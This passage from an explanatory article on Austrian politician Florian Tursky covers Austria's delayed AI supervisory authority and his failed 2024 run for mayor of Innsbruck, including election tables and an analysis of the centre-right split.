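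Days before the labelling duty began, Zorba argued in a Greens press release that the groundwork had long been done (Grüne, 2026). He said that the government could have built the authority directly on the desk by giving it powers and resources, but that the coalition partners had spent a year arguing over who should be in charge. His criticism has some merit, but his own party also had time to act. The Greens remained in government for a year after parliament approved the desk, and no authority was set up in that time.

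In October he contrasted Austria with Germany, which in the words of Grüne (2026) had settled its supervision by law long ago. That was an exaggeration, because Germany was also nearly a year late. Its law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from 22 July 2026.

The campaign group SOS Mitmensch (2026) approached the AI Service Desk in early October 2026 to complain about unlabelled deepfakes. By its account, the desk replied that Austria was behind in implementing the law and that no complaints body existed. When the group asked Pröll's office for a date, the office would not name one because talks were continuing. More than two and a half years earlier, Tursky had said the desk would handle such complaints in future.

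The strategy he had said he was revising has fared little better. In June 2026 Stocker was still citing the 2021 version as a guide for the government's own use of AI. In September he told Pröll to write a new one, and Grüne (2026) criticised the plan for having no timetable or budget. Pröll presented an agenda with fifteen fields of action on 19 November, in a speech entitled "Kipppunkt" (tipping point). APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the target for finishing the strategy. Pröll also proposed writing into the constitution that technological progress must serve people, which is close to what Tursky had meant by digital humanism.

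Two days after the speech, Pröll said on the radio that he was confident Austria would have a complaints body by the end of the year. According to News.at's *Pröll* (2026), he said the coalition was in the final stages of intensive talks and the partners had disagreed about the basic structure. He wanted to avoid duplication and "hundreds of authorities" with unclear responsibilities. NEOS, now one of the ÖVP's coalition partners, called for a single digital authority for all such matters. No appointment had become public by early December 2026, and the AI Service Desk was still an advice office.

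## Why did he leave office to run for mayor of Innsbruck, and why did he lose?

Tursky gave up his federal post for a contest that looked winnable. At the previous city election, in 2018, Innsbruck's centre-right groups had together won 31% of the vote, more than any single party. The Green mayor, Georg Willi, had lost his coalition. The ÖVP and two allied groups agreed to stop competing and made Tursky their joint candidate. But the ÖVP's deputy mayor then ran against him, and Tursky came fifth.

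### How Innsbruck elects its mayor

Voters choose the city council and the mayor on the same day, on separate ballot papers. The council's 40 seats go to the lists in proportion to their votes, and since 2023 a list has needed at least 4% of the vote to win any. A candidate for mayor needs more than half of the valid votes. If nobody gets that, the top two meet in a runoff, which in 2024 took place two weeks later. Citizens of other EU countries who live in the city can vote too, and they made up about a fifth of the 100,564 people on the electoral roll.

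Before 2012 the council elected the mayor, which suited a divided centre right. Stadt Innsbruck's *Statistische Quartalsblätter 1/2024* (2024), a bulletin from the city's statistics office, gives the example of 1994. That year Herwig van Staa broke away from the local ÖVP with a list called Für Innsbruck ("For Innsbruck"), and the split helped the Social Democrats (SPÖ) to first place, but the council still made van Staa mayor. Under direct election, a candidate now has to reach the top two before allies can help.

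Für Innsbruck held the mayor's office until 2018, when Willi beat its incumbent, Christine Oppitz-Plörer, in the runoff and became the first Green mayor of an Austrian state capital. According to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, his four-party coalition broke up in 2021 and some of his Greens split off. His opponents accused him of poor management and ideological politics.

### The alliance and the man it left out

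The joint list, Das Neue Innsbruck ("The New Innsbruck"), united the ÖVP, Für Innsbruck and the ÖVP seniors' association. It was meant to end 30 years of division and unseat Willi. *Filzmaier analysiert*, a newspaper column by the political scientist Peter Filzmaier (2024) published the day before the vote, described the agreement on Tursky as part of the rapprochement between the ÖVP and Für Innsbruck. Für Innsbruck may have found an outsider from Vienna easier to accept than a local ÖVP rival, though this is a guess.

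The local rival was Johannes Anzengruber, deputy mayor since February 2020. According to stol.it, he saw himself as Willi's natural challenger, and the choice of Tursky led to a bitter falling-out. Christoph Steiner (2024), a Tyrolean member of the Federal Council for the far-right FPÖ, said instead that Tursky had failed to talk to Anzengruber, who only wanted to be sure of staying deputy mayor. Steiner was mocking an opponent at the time and named no source. If he was right, the ÖVP could have avoided the split with a fairly small concession.

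Anzengruber announced on 19 October 2023 that he would run for mayor with his own list, according to his official biography, Stadt Innsbruck's *Ing. Mag. Anzengruber Johannes, BSc*. He called the list JA – Jetzt Innsbruck ("Innsbruck Now"). The ÖVP expelled him, and in December the council voted him out as deputy mayor. The communist newspaper Zeitung der Arbeit reports that the votes came from the FPÖ and the three groups backing Tursky.

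Tursky presented himself as an outsider and a man of action, with plans for business, science and attracting investment to the city. He also relied on the ÖVP's networks in the city and had the largest campaign budget, 700,000 euros. Anzengruber, who used to run an alpine inn, campaigned as a fighter against party machines, although he had spent years in city politics.

Tursky's main tactical argument was that he was the only challenger with a real chance of beating Willi. He said Willi would win a runoff against the FPÖ candidate, Markus Lassenberger. That was a reasonable case for choosing a centre-right candidate over Lassenberger, but it applied just as well to Anzengruber.

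### Leaving Vienna

Early in 2024, Peter Nindler reported in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, the main regional newspaper, that Tursky planned to remain state secretary during the campaign and step down after the election. Instead, he left office on 13 March, a month before polling day.

The analyst Filzmaier thought Tursky had to leave office to avoid being attacked for trying to do both jobs. In his view, a full-time job in Vienna, with appointments all over Austria, was incompatible with an intensive local campaign, and a state secretary could hardly do his work from a party office in Innsbruck. Tursky did not give this explanation himself, but it fits the change of plan.

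Filzmaier also thought that Tursky had not given up much. The National Council election was due that autumn, and nobody knew whether the next government would have a state secretary for digital affairs, so Tursky was risking perhaps half a year in office.

### The result

Thirteen lists ran in the election on 14 April 2024, each with its own candidate for mayor. Turnout rose from 50.4% to 60.5%. The table shows the eight lists that won seats, based on figures from Stadt Innsbruck.

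| List | Council votes | Share | Seats | Candidate for mayor | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 11,286 | 18.9% | 8 | Georg Willi | 13,543 | 22.9% |
| JA – Jetzt Innsbruck | 10,067 | 16.8% | 8 | Johannes Anzengruber | 11,455 | 19.4% |
| FPÖ | 9,096 | 15.2% | 7 | Markus Lassenberger | 9,418 | 15.9% |
| SPÖ | 8,122 | 13.6% | 6 | Elisabeth Mayr | 9,000 | 15.2% |
| Das Neue Innsbruck | 6,073 | 10.2% | 4 | Florian Tursky | 6,156 | 10.4% |
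| Communists (KPÖ) | 4,020 | 6.7% | 3 | Pia Tomedi | 2,400 | 4.1% |
| Liste Fritz | 3,291 | 5.5% | 2 | Andrea Haselwanter-Schneider | 2,736 | 4.6% |
| Alternative Liste | 2,889 | 4.8% | 2 | Mesut Onay | 1,392 | 2.4% |

The Local's *Surprising Mayoral Election Result in Innsbruck* (2024) called Tursky's 10.4% a significant defeat. Both stol.it and Filzmaier had counted him among four candidates with a realistic chance of reaching the runoff. Neither had included Mayr, who finished almost five points ahead of Tursky. Filzmaier did warn readers not to trust the polls, some of which had very small samples or came from the parties.

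In the runoff on 28 April, Anzengruber beat Willi by 30,648 votes to 20,787, or 59.6% to 40.4%. On 18 September the Verfassungsgerichtshof (2024), Austria's Constitutional Court, rejected a challenge to the election by Gerald Depaoli's list, which had missed the 4% threshold.

The comparison with 2018 reflects worse on Tursky than his fifth place does. The next table uses the breakdown in Stadt Innsbruck's *Gemeinderats- und Bürgermeisterwahl 14. April 2024* (2024), and its 2024 total is the sum of the two lists.

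| | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Für Innsbruck, 2018 | 8,270 | 16.2% | 7 |
| ÖVP, 2018 | 6,230 | 12.2% | 5 |
| Seniors' association, 2018 | 1,392 | 2.7% | 1 |
| **All three, 2018** | **15,892** | **31.0%** | **13** |
| Das Neue Innsbruck, 2024 | 6,073 | 10.2% | 4 |
| JA – Jetzt Innsbruck, 2024 | 10,067 | 16.8% | 8 |
| **Both, 2024** | **16,140** | **27.0%** | **12** |

Das Neue Innsbruck won four seats, down from the 13 its three member groups had won separately. The ÖVP alone got more votes in 2018 than the alliance did in 2024, although far fewer people voted in 2018. If the alliance spent its entire budget, its campaign cost about 115 euros per vote.

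### How much did the split cost him?

Anzengruber's list, JA, took 16.8%, and Tursky's, Das Neue Innsbruck, fell almost 21 points short of its three member groups' combined 2018 result, so the split looks like the obvious cause. The district results, which exclude postal votes, mostly support this. In the ten districts where the three groups had been strongest in 2018, JA won 24.3% and Das Neue Innsbruck 10.5%. In Arzl-Dorf, Anzengruber's home district, Tursky's list finished 41.7 points below the groups' 2018 result and JA took 38.8%. The city's statisticians concluded that most centre-right voters had chosen Anzengruber's list.

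But the split explains only part of the loss. In the city centre, Tursky's list was down 15.4 points, while JA won only 8.5%. Even if every JA vote there had come from the old centre-right groups, about seven points must have gone elsewhere. Citywide, the two lists together got about as many votes as the three groups had in 2018, while valid votes rose by more than 8,600. On balance, the centre right gained almost nothing from the higher turnout.

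Before the vote, Filzmaier argued that the ÖVP's infighting had not already ended in disaster because its rivals were just as divided. Willi was at odds with many Greens, the FPÖ had two leading figures, and a former SPÖ group leader, Helmut Buchacher, was standing with his own list. These quarrels mattered much less than the ÖVP's, because only the ÖVP had lost a politician who could take more votes than the party itself. Buchacher's list got 177 votes, and the SPÖ gained more votes than any other party already on the council.

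Tursky and Anzengruber together won 17,611 votes for mayor, or 29.8%, well ahead of Willi's first-round result. A united candidacy might still have lost, because it would have needed to win a runoff, and the centre right had lost the 2018 runoff to Willi. Not all of Anzengruber's voters would have followed Tursky, either. Some presumably liked Anzengruber because he had defied the party, and his list also came second in the FPÖ's strongest districts, with 17.4%.

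If Anzengruber had not stood, Tursky would have had to overtake Lassenberger, who was 3,262 votes ahead of him, to reach the runoff. About 29% of Anzengruber's voters would have been enough if the rest had stayed at home or voted for Willi. If a fifth of them had gone to Lassenberger, Tursky would have needed almost half. That seems achievable for the only centre-right candidate, so the split in the centre-right vote may well have kept him out of the runoff.

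It is harder to say whether he would then have beaten Willi. In the runoff, Anzengruber did best in the FPÖ's strongholds, where he won 75.6%, and Stadt Innsbruck attributes his victory partly to FPÖ voters. Many of them probably just wanted Willi gone and might have voted for Tursky too. But Anzengruber could present himself as an opponent of the party machines, which Tursky, as their candidate, could not.

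### Was he the wrong candidate?

Voters could back one list for the council and another list's candidate for mayor, so comparing a candidate's votes with their list's gives a rough measure of personal appeal. Willi got 20% more votes than his list, Anzengruber 14% more, Mayr 11% more and Lassenberger 4% more. Tursky got only 83 more votes than his list, or about 1%. Supporters of small lists had good reason to choose one of the leading candidates for mayor, but on balance hardly any of them chose Tursky.

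Tursky won none of the city's 147 regular voting precincts in the race for mayor. He did much better in the care homes, where he won 22.0% of the vote to Anzengruber's 14.1%, perhaps because of the seniors' association or an older loyalty to the ÖVP.

With hindsight, the ÖVP expelled a candidate who could beat Willi when it expelled Anzengruber. Part of his appeal came from that quarrel, so he might have done less well as the official candidate. Still, he won without the alliance, its budget or the party's organisation. Because the choice of Tursky drove Anzengruber out, it is hard to separate the split from the choice of candidate when explaining Tursky's defeat.

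The effect of Tursky's federal role is the least certain. Steiner claimed that the ÖVP had created the post of state secretary to make Tursky known before he ran in Innsbruck, and that this had failed because nobody knew him in Austria or in the city. The first claim is doubtful, because the vacancy in May 2022 came from two sudden resignations almost two years before the election, and Steiner offered no evidence of a plan. The second claim fits Tursky's weak personal vote, but people may also have known him and preferred someone else.

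Voters may also have punished Tursky for the federal government's record, though national trends were a poor guide to this election. The FPÖ had strong momentum nationally and still lost 3.4 points in Innsbruck. Keeping his job in Vienna until mid-March probably did hurt Tursky. If Filzmaier was right that he could not combine the job with a campaign, he had only a month to campaign fully, while Anzengruber, who had been on the council since 2018, had been running since October.

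### What became of his federal post

The government did not replace him as state secretary. On 21 March, MPs from the ÖVP and the Greens proposed moving digital affairs from the Finance Ministry to the Chancellery, where Claudia Plakolm was already state secretary for youth and civilian service. The change took effect on 1 May 2024. The Finance Ministry kept responsibility for broadband and the Federal Computing Centre, the state's IT provider. This undid much of the 2022 reshuffle, which had put digital affairs and telecommunications under one state secretary.

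The National Council debated the move on 17 April, three days after the Innsbruck vote. Eva-Maria Himmelbauer (2024) of the ÖVP conceded that it would be better to keep the two fields together, but said a newcomer would have had only six months and the opposition would have attacked that as well. She also said the data strategy Tursky had promised for the end of March still had to be completed. Her colleague Wolfgang Gerstl (2024) argued that the civil servants would carry on as before and only the political responsibility would change.

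The opposition saw little point in the change. Muna Duzdar (2024) of the SPÖ said that splitting up the field just before an election made no sense, and that nobody in committee had been able to say what it would cost. She accused the government of giving Plakolm a digital playground for the campaign. Nikolaus Scherak (2024) of NEOS also doubted that the change would achieve anything, but his party generally lets governments divide up their ministries as they like. According to Parlament Österreich's *Bericht des Verfassungsausschusses* (2024), NEOS voted with the government on the disputed parts in committee, and the SPÖ and FPÖ voted against.

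In the Federal Council a week later, Steiner asked why digital affairs could not stay where they were for the last few months. He attributed the move to rivalry between Nehammer and Brunner, again without evidence. But his question was fair, since Brunner was already responsible for the field and could have kept it until the election. Himmelbauer's concession suggests that the move was meant more to give digital policy a public face than to run it better.

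Arlamovsky (2024) complained that since Tursky resigned in mid-March, Plakolm had behaved as if she were in charge, and added that this always happened when responsibilities moved. Tursky had been in the same position for his first ten weeks in 2022.

All parties agreed on one part of the law. When a minister entrusts a state secretary with particular tasks, the minister must now promptly publish the scope of those tasks and the starting date in the Federal Law Gazette. Being entrusted with tasks gives the state secretary authority to instruct the ministry's staff and also affects the state secretary's pay. Arlamovsky said the publication requirement came from a NEOS motion in the Federal Council, and Gerstl confirmed that he had taken it from the opposition there. Such a notice in 2022 would have shown exactly what Brunner had entrusted to Tursky.

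### After April 2024

Tursky chaired the Innsbruck ÖVP at the time of the election, and as lead candidate he was in line for one of his list's four council seats. In the debate of 17 April, Gerstl thanked him for taking on his new task and told him that Rome was not built in a day either. His party colleagues evidently expected him to continue in city politics. The record used here ends that month and does not show whether he took the seat, how long he led the city party or what work he has done since.
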